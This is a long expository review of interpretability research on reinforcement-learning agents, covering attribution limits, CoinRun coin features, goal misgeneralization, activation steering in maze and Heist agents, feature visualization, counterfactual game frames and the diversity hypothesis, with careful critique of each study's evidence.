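An attribution divides up an existing output. It doesn't measure what would happen if a feature were removed, though people often read it that way. Suppose a network's alarm is min(a₁ + a₂, 1), where a₁ and a₂ are two buzzsaw detectors, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients give each detector an attribution of ½, but removing either one leaves the alarm at 1. Removing a feature with zero attribution can also change the output. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is min(a₁, a₂),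 with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. All of the attribution goes to a₁, yet setting a₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to changes in an input near its current value. This holds for any method that meets two conditions. Its attributions must add up to the change in output, and when a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method must treat each input as if it were on its own. Integrated gradients meet both conditions.

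The proof constructs models that have the same attributions but behave differently. For instance, one function might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, while another climbs to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Both give the activation an attribution of 1, but increasing the activation slightly further would raise the first function's output and lower the second's.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions from a particular trained network may still be useful. Hilton and colleagues' attributions led them to a channel that mattered for avoiding buzzsaws, but the result means that the attributions alone couldn't establish that it mattered. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the change in question, which can outperform complex attribution methods. Running an edited agent on 10,000 levels follows the same principle.

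The edit has three other advantages. First, it tests the policy, whereas the researchers had found the features by explaining the value estimate, which doesn't choose the agent's moves. The large rise in buzzsaw deaths shows that the policy relies on the same direction. Second, the edited agent sees ordinary game screens, so blurs and black patches can't have caused the result. Its later layers do receive unusual activations, but if those had just disrupted the network, the agent should have started dying from other hazards too. Third, the test could easily have failed, because if the label had been wrong, deleting the feature might have changed nothing or made the agent miss its jumps.

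However, the edit shows only that the agent needs the feature to avoid some buzzsaws. The feature may also respond to other things, and the edit doesn't show how the later layers turn it into a jump.

Both of Hilton and colleagues' edits made the agent worse, which left open whether editing could also improve one. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows that it can, at least in small networks. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two failing agents as text and asked it to repair them in a single attempt. One agent never got its car up the hill in MountainCar, and the other hovered without landing in LunarLander. Over 1,024 games each, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% in MountainCar and from 0% to 85.6% in LunarLander. But these agents have only about 5,000 weights each and receive a few numbers, such as position and speed, instead of an image. The edited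 networks also carry out textbook solutions to the two tasks, so Claude seems to have written a known answer into the weights. Repairing the CoinRun agent's false coin would need a different approach, since no textbook describes how its third layer should tell a coin from a yellow-brown curve.

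## Can an agent's features tell us which goal it pursues?

Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in a CoinRun agent. This shows that the agent can detect coins, but not that it is trying to reach them, since just running right is enough to reach the coin in ordinary levels.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. On this definition, an agent can have a goal even if nothing in its network represents that goal. Whether the network does represent it is a separate and much harder question.

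### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still handled obstacles and enemies well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only if they bumped into it. The 2022 conference version of the paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability instead.

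Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, while a simple program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got it 55.5% of the time. Over so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish that the agent was looking for coins. The agent may have passed more coins because it avoided monsters and survived longer. A fairer comparison would be the same agent playing with an invisible coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

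Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often its position was random in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. A commenter on Koch and Langosco's blog post noted that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but also that agents died or got stuck more often. That may explain some of the drop, since agents that die or get stuck can't go on to run past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

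A few training levels with the coin out of place may not always be enough to teach an agent to seek the coin. If there is one such level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training based on *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own, which is large on exactly the levels where running right fails. The paper shows that an agent that approximately maximizes its average return can misgeneralize in this way, but one that minimizes its worst expected regret can't. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

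### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Koch and colleagues suspect that their agents learned to run right because it is such a simple rule for choosing actions. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, so it could not rely on position. They then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, so colour mattered more than shape.

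That preference doesn't hold in general. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though some shapes and colours had much more influence than others.

They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and tested whether the choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object. In their model, the probability of choosing A over B is

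1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)),

so an object that scores one point more than another wins 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. By Koch and colleagues' definition, this is good evidence that the agents have goals, because 24 numbers predict most of their choices in situations that training never covered.

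The scores also depended on the agent's earlier training. After training on a second object, agents were still partly drawn to the first object's features, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to rely on it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple simulation of training, without looking inside the networks.

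### What the value estimate shows about the coin

Moving the coin also helps with the collinearity problem described earlier, because it separates the coin from the long wall at the end of the level. Researchers can then look at what each contributes to the value estimate.

jbkjr and Langosco did this with the network and tools that Hilton and colleagues had published. They first checked that this agent also ignored a moved coin, and it did. So a network with a clear coin feature, whose value estimate rises when it detects a coin in the usual place, can still belong to an agent that doesn't go after coins.

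In the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the search for features on these levels, they found several whose examples included many coins, but also buzzsaws or coloured ground. They considered this inconclusive and thought a graph of the value estimate over one whole game was clearer. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

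Jacob Hilton replied that there was "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had reservations about the attributions. The published network came from the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares, so the test changed two things at once. The missing squares could matter because the coin feature also responded to one of them.

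Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to measure their attributions. The method selects directions with large attributions, so it might miss a coin direction with a small one. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones.

Even if the coin's attribution did shrink, there are two possible reasons, as Hilton noted. Suppose a coin at the end of a level has an activation of 1, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 to the value. An attribution of 0.01 for a moved coin could mean that the activation fell to 0.2, so the network barely detects the coin there. It could also mean that the activation is still 1 but each unit now adds only 0.01, so the network clearly detects the coin but the agent largely ignores it.

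The 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' paper includes gradient maps of the value estimate, which highlight the end wall strongly and the coin only occasionally. The researchers conclude that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, but the coin may matter too. These maps explain the critic, not the policy. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials. "Move right" therefore describes the policy better than "reach the wall", even though the wall raises the value estimate.

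### Does the network represent the coin at all?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. They let an agent trained on ordinary levels ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure. The agent rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

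Two helpers were then trained to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen as input, and it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and in no steps without one. The other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

This suggests that the coin was at least hard to read from that layer, but the helper may have settled on ledges because that worked well enough. The coin may also be clearer in earlier layers. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis on an agent for the Procgen game Heist, used simple classifiers to read the agent's current target from each layer. The classifiers were right 99% of the time in the third convolutional layer but only 77% in the layer just before the output. Hilton and colleagues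 also found their coin feature in a third convolutional layer, though in a different network from Trinh's.

A decision tree policy avoids some of this uncertainty because a person can check whether any of its tests refer to the goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses such a tree to detect goal misgeneralization in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. After further training on randomized levels, the new tree solved them and was still readable.

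### A maze agent with two destinations

Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent from Koch and Langosco's group. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. In tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues recorded about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the point where the routes split. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze influences which one it pursues.

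They also argue that cheese attracts the agent more when it is closer in a straight line, even at the same walking distance. The evidence for this is weaker because the two distances are strongly correlated (0.89) and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%.

To test whether the 11 cheese-tracking channels affect the agent's choice, they replaced those channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable move at the split changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the route partly through the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry other information as well. A second test measured the average change in the action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes:

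| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Most of the change from replacing the cheese channels occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only cheese.

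### Redirecting the agent

In their best-known edit, Mini and colleagues changed one activation out of 32,768, setting one cell of a cheese-tracking channel to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and headed for the matching part of the maze. The edit worked reliably for targets towards the upper right and less well elsewhere.

The scores given earlier for such edits (0.647 and 0.695) are the average probabilities of taking each step along the shortest route in mazes without cheese, not success rates. At 0.65 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after detours.

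Another edit used a "cheese vector", which is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

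These edits show that the channels help steer the agent, which no attribution map could establish. It is less clear whether the edits change its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so the edit may just stop the network from detecting cheese there. Likewise, an agent that always seeks cheese would change course if an edit made its network detect cheese somewhere else. To show that an edit changes the goal, researchers would need evidence that the network still detects the cheese when the agent stops pursuing it.

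The same kind of edit would be informative in CoinRun. If activating the coin feature in the middle of a level didn't draw the agent there, the feature would detect coins, but the policy wouldn't use it as a destination.

The Heist study examined an agent with several targets. In Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels in the network responded to all of the targets at different strengths, rather than each target having its own channels. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key only 52% of the time. Shifts this large produce unusual activations, so they may not work through the mechanism that normally selects a target.

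Setting activations to zero, which is within their normal range, gave stronger evidence. When the researcher zeroed the activations for three arms of the maze, the agent always went down the fourth. After the keys and the gem swapped places, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them. The edit controlled where the agent went without changing which object it preferred.

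## Can images be generated that show what an agent responds to?

Researchers labelled CoinRun's coin and buzzsaw features by looking at the game frames that activated them most. Real frames can mislead when two things always appear together, as coins and long walls do in CoinRun. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends generating images instead, because this can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause.

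### Activation maximization

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its images. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Let f(x) be the activation of a chosen neuron for image x. The method starts from random noise, computes how f changes with each pixel, and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises f:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times. The target can also be a whole channel or an output, such as a Q-value. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the search can only aim for a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

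An image optimized to maximize a network's output is usually meaningless without further constraints. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) maximized an image classifier's output for "bell pepper", they got an unrecognizable pattern. This happens partly because many convolutional layers, including DQN's first two, move their filters several pixels at a time, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

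*Feature Visualization* describes three kinds of remedy:

- Frequency penalties discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They suppress noise but also real edges.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale between steps favour patterns that still work when they move slightly. Small shifts are called jitter.
- A learned prior limits the search to images that a second network, trained on real examples, can draw.

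### The Atari Model Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games. All the agents used DQN's convolutional design. Five of the algorithms train with gradients, and the other two are evolutionary, meaning they make random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score.

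The first layer's filters apply directly to the pixels, so people can inspect their weights directly. In image classifiers, many of these filters are crisp edge detectors. Gradient-trained Atari agents had some similar but less crisp filters, perhaps because Atari graphics are so simple. In Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked closer to random. The evolutionary agents' filters were irregular even when the agents scored competitively, so regular filters aren't necessary for good play.

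Each filter has separate weights for the four frames in the stack. In gradient-trained agents, the newest frame had the largest weights, but evolutionary agents did not show this pattern. Such and colleagues also ranked the games by how heavily DQN weighted older frames. Three of the top four were among eight games where an earlier study, using a more elaborate measure, had found that DQN relies on memory.

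The researchers then generated images for two of the algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, starting from four frames of noise and in most cases using only jitter. Images for first-layer neurons showed edge patterns. In Pong, images for third-layer neurons showed vertical lines and small ball-like objects. In Seaquest, the image for one of Rainbow's output neurons showed a recognizable submarine and seabed. Rainbow predicts how likely different returns are, and this neuron roughly represented the probability of a low return. Images that maximized or minimized DQN's Q-value outputs showed nothing recognizable.

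The generated images often made sense only alongside real frames. The image for one Rainbow neuron contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. The real image patches that activated this neuron most showed the submarine blinking because it was about to run out of air. The image for another neuron was unclear, but the patches that activated it most showed the submarine near the surface. The researchers also tuned the penalties by hand to make the third-layer images look better, which doesn't ensure that the images are more accurate.

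### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

The team that found the coin and buzzsaw features also tried activation maximization on their CoinRun agent. The first layer gave images comparable to an image classifier's, but beyond it they got only "featureless clouds of color". They tried many remedies:

- They increased and decreased the jitter. Rotation and scaling seemed less suitable, since the game's own images don't rotate or change size.
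- The clouds tended towards extreme colours, such as pure yellow or magenta, so they added a penalty on first-layer activations. The extreme patches shrank, but the images became no clearer.
- They tried other objectives, such as maximizing a mixture of channels, or matching the direction of a real frame's activations.
- They retrained the agent with procedurally generated sprites (the small pictures of characters and objects), and with noise added to the images.
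- They briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it.

None of this noticeably improved the images. The team's explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognize each kind of object from a small configuration of pixels, and a network that relies on this shortcut can respond unpredictably to images from outside the game.

Suppose a unit computes red + green − 2 × blue for each pixel, where each colour value ranges from 0 to 1. A coin pixel with the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) scores 1.5, and nothing else in the game scores as high. The gradient points towards more red, more green and less blue, so activation maximization turns the pixels pure yellow, which scores 2. The unit detects coins reliably in the game, but the image that activates it most is a yellow patch with no coin in it.

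This explanation fits the clear coin and buzzsaw features that real frames revealed in the same network, but the experiments don't prove it. Varied sprites should make such shortcuts less useful, yet they didn't help. The team responds that simple visual shortcuts were enough even in the modified game.

Atari agents were similarly difficult. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) generated images to maximize a DQN's outputs, using penalties, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, but the images still looked nothing like the game.

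Even a clear generated image could be misleading. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good generated image of "cat" should activate much the same units throughout a classifier as photographs of cats do. It reports that classifiers process generated images largely along different paths from natural ones. The same check would work on an agent, by comparing the activations for a generated coin with those for coins from the game at every layer.

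### Searching only among realistic frames

Rupprecht and colleagues solved the problem of unrecognizable images with a learned prior, which Such and colleagues had also suggested for Atari. Rupprecht's team recorded 10,000 frames of an agent's play and trained a variational autoencoder on them. The network's encoder compresses a frame into a 100-dimensional code, and its decoder reconstructs the frame from that code. The decoder can also generate new frames from new codes.

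An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose Pong's ball, because a few wrong pixels barely affect its total error. The researchers therefore gave more weight to errors in places that a gradient saliency map highlighted. They also trained the autoencoder to redraw frames so that the agent's outputs stayed the same. To test the result, they let agents play while receiving only redrawn frames:

| Game | Ordinary autoencoder | Saliency weighting only | Full method | Real frames |
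|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 95 | 98 | 109 | 108 |
| Q*bert | 26 | 28 | 31 | 64 |

The redrawn Pong frames contain everything the agent needs to get its usual score. The agent lost about half its score with the redrawn Q*bert frames, so they probably omit or distort something it relies on.

To find an interesting frame, the researchers choose an objective and adjust the code by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps it close to typical codes. Several of their objectives use smooth versions of the highest and lowest Q-values:

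M = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

m = Σ qᵢ exp(−βqᵢ) / Σ exp(−βqᵢ),

where qᵢ is the Q-value of action i, and a larger β brings M and m closer to the true maximum and minimum. With β = 1, Q-values of 5, 4 and 1 give M = 4.68 and m = 1.21. Making M small finds frames where even the best action has a low value. Making M − m large finds critical frames, where one action is much better than another. In Kung Fu Master, for example, critical frames showed enemies approaching from both sides.

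When the researchers generated Seaquest frames that maximized the Q-value of each action in turn, many frames showed a nearly empty oxygen gauge, whichever action they had chosen. Only "up" makes sense with so little air, so they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

The deaths are strong evidence of the weakness. The generated frames are weaker evidence, because an agent that rarely surfaces is often low on air, so the autoencoder's training frames probably contained many low air gauges. The autoencoder might therefore draw low gauges often, regardless of the Q-values. Frames generated from random codes, without any objective, would have shown how common low gauges are by default. The researchers acknowledge that the 10,000 recorded frames could have revealed the same flaw, but a handful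 of generated frames is much quicker to review.

They also tested agents in a driving simulator. Frames generated to favour braking mostly showed cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which they interpreted as a tendency to brake needlessly. They trained another agent among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The 16 frames generated to have a low expected return showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no imminent collision with a person, so they suspected that the agent didn't recognize the danger of hitting people. In a version of the simulator where pedestrians stepped into the road while looking at their phones, the same agent ran them over.

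The accidents confirm that the agent was dangerous, but pedestrians may be missing from the generated images because of the image model's limits. The model learned from the same environment, where nobody stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to draw that scene even if the agent would have given it a very low value. The model doesn't just copy its training data, since in 73% of generated frames more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the nearest training frame. But rearranging familiar cars and buildings is easier than drawing an event that never happened in training.

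### The smallest change that alters the move

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, start from a real frame and generate a similar one in which the agent should act differently. In one Space Invaders example, removing an alien is supposed to change the move from "left and shoot" to "right". The method has four steps:

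1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. A rival network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. The 16 numbers therefore describe the scene without the details that affect the agent's action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it has to use the probabilities to fill in the missing details.
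3. For a new action, the method changes the agent's hidden activations as little as possible while making that action more likely. A second autoencoder keeps the activations realistic.
4. The generator combines the resulting probabilities with the original 16 numbers and draws the new frame.

The change is minimal in the agent's hidden layer, but may not be on the screen. Some frames were easy to interpret. For instance, a Seaquest submarine would turn around and fire if an enemy appeared on its left. Another Seaquest frame contained two submarines, which never happens in the game.

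In a first study, 30 people rated how real Space Invaders frames looked, from 1 to 6. The average was 4.0 for generated frames and 5.0 for real ones. A second study tested whether the frames were useful. Olson and colleagues trained a normal agent and one that couldn't see its own ship, with similar scores. Sixty people watched both play and guessed which was flawed. Half of them then saw generated frames. The other half saw the most similar real frames, by hidden activations, in which the agent had acted differently. Everyone then guessed again:

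| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent, before → after | Named the exact flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% → 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% → 47% | 17% |

Both groups had a second chance to guess, so that can't explain the improvement. The real frames came from a collection of 25 million, but were often so different from the original that people couldn't tell which difference mattered. But the task suited the generated frames. The flawed agent couldn't see its ship, and the ship never moved in the frames generated for that agent, so people only had to notice which object stayed put. The researchers had also chosen a setting for this agent that made the changes more visible.

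The generator's training never checks whether the agent would really choose the new action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, checked this by giving the frames back to the agents. They also tested their own method, which treats all the frames that lead to one action as a category, and trains a network to translate frames from one category to another. The table shows how often the agent chose the intended action:

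| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | Huber and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 17% | 53% |

The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so random choice would match the intended action 20% of the time for Pac-Man and 17% for Space Invaders. The older method did no better than chance for three of the five agents, and only one percentage point better for the normal Space Invaders agent. The test may be too harsh, because it repeated one generated frame four times to fill the agent's input, which makes every object appear to stand still, but the newer method was tested the same way.

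A frame that fails this test isn't a true counterfactual, even if it helps people spot an object the agent ignores. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method succeeded in the user study because it leaves irrelevant objects unchanged.

Their own study gave 81 people the harder task of identifying the object that mattered most to each of the three Pac-Man agents. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without generated frames, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the newer one. Neither method helped people choose the better agent for a given goal, and some participants complained about visual glitches. *ACTER* (2024) explains failures with counterfactual sequences of moves instead of images. People in its study preferred counterfactuals but diagnosed failures no better with them, and the paper warns that counterfactuals can give users false confidence.

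### What the image model contributes

A stronger image model makes the pictures easier to read, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the image model. For example, Rupprecht and colleagues' method produced reasonable frames for Montezuma's Revenge even though the DQN had failed to learn a meaningful policy, so a sensible-looking scene is not evidence that the agent understands it. A useful control would be to keep the image model and objective but replace the agent with an untrained network. Anything that appeared just as often in the new frames would probably come from the image model.

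Olson and colleagues found that the image model also sometimes left out small objects, such as shots in Space Invaders, and they warn that this could be a serious problem in Pong. A shot might be missing because it affects the agent's choice, or just because the generator failed to draw it. *SAFE-RL* (2024) criticizes both this method and the newer one for often producing implausible or meaningless frames, and proposes using saliency maps to guide the generator.

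Research on this approach is still limited. Saulières found only five works on counterfactual states, three of which used generative adversarial networks, the type of image generator in the newer method. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari. It also describes RACCER, which searches for states that the agent can reach instead of generating new ones. Both RACCER and editing the game's state directly avoid impossible scenes like the one with two submarines. But the agent may still respond erratically to a realistic frame if it never reached a similar state during training.

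## Does training on more varied levels make an agent's features easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues could use real frames to clearly label CoinRun features that generated images could not explain, but only in agents trained on many levels. An agent trained on a fixed set of 100 levels had features that focused on irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggested that it had memorized how many steps were left in each level.

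### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues propose a *diversity hypothesis*, which they word as an "if and only if" claim. Sufficiently varied training tends to produce interpretable features, and such features tend not to arise without it. The variety has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features, so object detectors, for example, would need varied arrangements of objects.

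The "only if" claim is that interpretable features develop only when the training levels are varied. People can interpret a feature like "coin" because it means the same thing on every level. An agent that only plays 100 levels can do just as well by recognizing a particular hill next to a particular ledge, so training doesn't favor the general feature.

The "if" claim is that varied training levels are enough to produce interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues don't mean this strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. An agent could see thousands of different clouds and never learn to tell them apart, since clouds don't affect the game. The researchers still expect the claim to hold very often in practice, because a lack of variety is usually what limits generalization.

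The hypothesis mentions abstraction because of a pattern inside the network. The easiest layer to interpret was the third, which detects objects, and CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. This fits the hypothesis, but the network's design could explain it more simply. Each unit in the third layer takes input from a patch of the image just large enough for an object and its surroundings, so object detectors might appear there whatever the game randomizes. Changing the number of training levels is a better test because the network's design stays the same.

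### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its contribution to the value estimate made sense. Each agent also played 10,000 games on unseen levels. These are the averages:

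| Training levels | Interpretable features | Lowest and highest of the four ratings | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4%, 53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6%, 23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10%, 21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24%, 45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54%, 90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75%, 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70%, 96% | 99% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so their scores there would not have revealed any of these differences.

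The overall trend is strong, since every rating for agents trained on 10,000 or more levels is higher than every rating for agents trained on 3,000 or fewer. The details are much less certain because the two researchers often disagreed. For one of the 100-level agents, the first researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second rated 8.75%. For one of the 10,000-level agents, the ratings were 90% and 56%.

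Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose from 63% to 74%, while average interpretability appeared to fall from 20% to 14%. That fall depends on the single rating of 52.5% at 100 levels. Without it, the average for 100 levels would be 9%, and interpretability would have risen slightly. The ratings are too noisy to show whether interpretability rose or fell, but most features remained unreadable even as the agents got better at new levels.

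Going from 10,000 to 30,000 training levels raised success on unseen levels by only about one percentage point, while interpretability rose from 68% to 85%. This contrast depends partly on measuring success rather than failure, since the failure rate roughly halved, from 2.5% to 1.2%.

Hilton and colleagues point out two flaws in their method. They could sometimes guess that an agent had trained on few levels because its value estimate rose so smoothly, so the scoring was not fully blind. They also found the scoring tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which can bias the result. Stopping early could hardly have produced a rise from 14% to 84% by itself. The imperfect blinding is more worrying because the clue was strongest for the agents they expected to score badly. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

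### What else could explain the trend

The scoring rule favours features that generalize. The researchers marked a feature down if it gave importance to background objects, because the background has no effect on the game. But a feature might respond to a hill that, on one training level, always appears 30 steps before the coin. A person could easily understand this feature, and it would correctly explain why the value estimate rises there, yet it would still get a low mark. Some of the link between generalization and interpretability may therefore come from how the researchers defined "interpretable".

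A toy experiment shows how a network can look like a mess to someone searching for general features and still be orderly. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to squeeze a list of 10,000 numbers, x, into two numbers, h, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each input has 10,000 features, each a number that is zero 99.9% of the time. When the training set was small, the network stored individual examples, which sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one per corner, while the feature directions formed a confusing scatter. When the training set was large, the network stored features instead. Five of them formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

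The features of a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels might similarly correspond to particular levels instead of objects. That would support the claim that features are interpretable only if the training levels are varied enough, if "interpretable" means "corresponds to a general feature of the game", but not if it means "possible for a person to understand".

The toy networks also show that other factors matter besides variety. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the results, found that general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, or after roughly 10,000 examples. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that with better-tuned training, memorizing remained the best way to fit the training data up to about 500,000 examples. A simple counting rule doesn't fit CoinRun either, because every level contains a coin, so even the 100-level agents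 had seen 100 coins.

Overfitting could also be the cause. Hilton and colleagues propose that training on more levels produces features that generalize, and that such features are easier to interpret. If so, other ways of reducing overfitting, such as penalizing large weights or randomly altering the training images, should help too. An agent trained on few levels could then have interpretable features, and the "only if" claim would be wrong as worded. The experiment varied only the number of levels, so it can't separate the effect of level variety from that of reduced overfitting.

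The trend might also be specific to the value estimate, since the researchers chose the features by their effect on it. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how much information an agent's hidden activations contain about which training level it is playing. On Procgen, they compared ordinary PPO agents, whose policy and value estimate share most of a network, with agents that had a separate network for each. The separate value network's activations contained 35% more information about the level than the shared network's, and the separate policy network's contained 20% less.

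The difference makes sense because the value depends on everything still to come in the level, while the best move often depends only on what is nearby. An agent trained on few levels might therefore use the scenery to estimate value but still use an interpretable buzzsaw feature to decide when to jump. Rating the interpretability of features chosen by their effect on the logits would test this.

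In the same study, randomly altering the training images improved scores on both training levels and new ones, but had little effect on how much information the activations contained about the level. This is a reason to doubt that better generalization always comes with fewer level-specific features.

### Later evidence

Few later studies have tested this, and none repeats the CoinRun experiment. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 and found that agents generalized better with more levels, but it did not examine their features. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examined features using Hilton and colleagues' five-layer design, but only in a single Heist agent.

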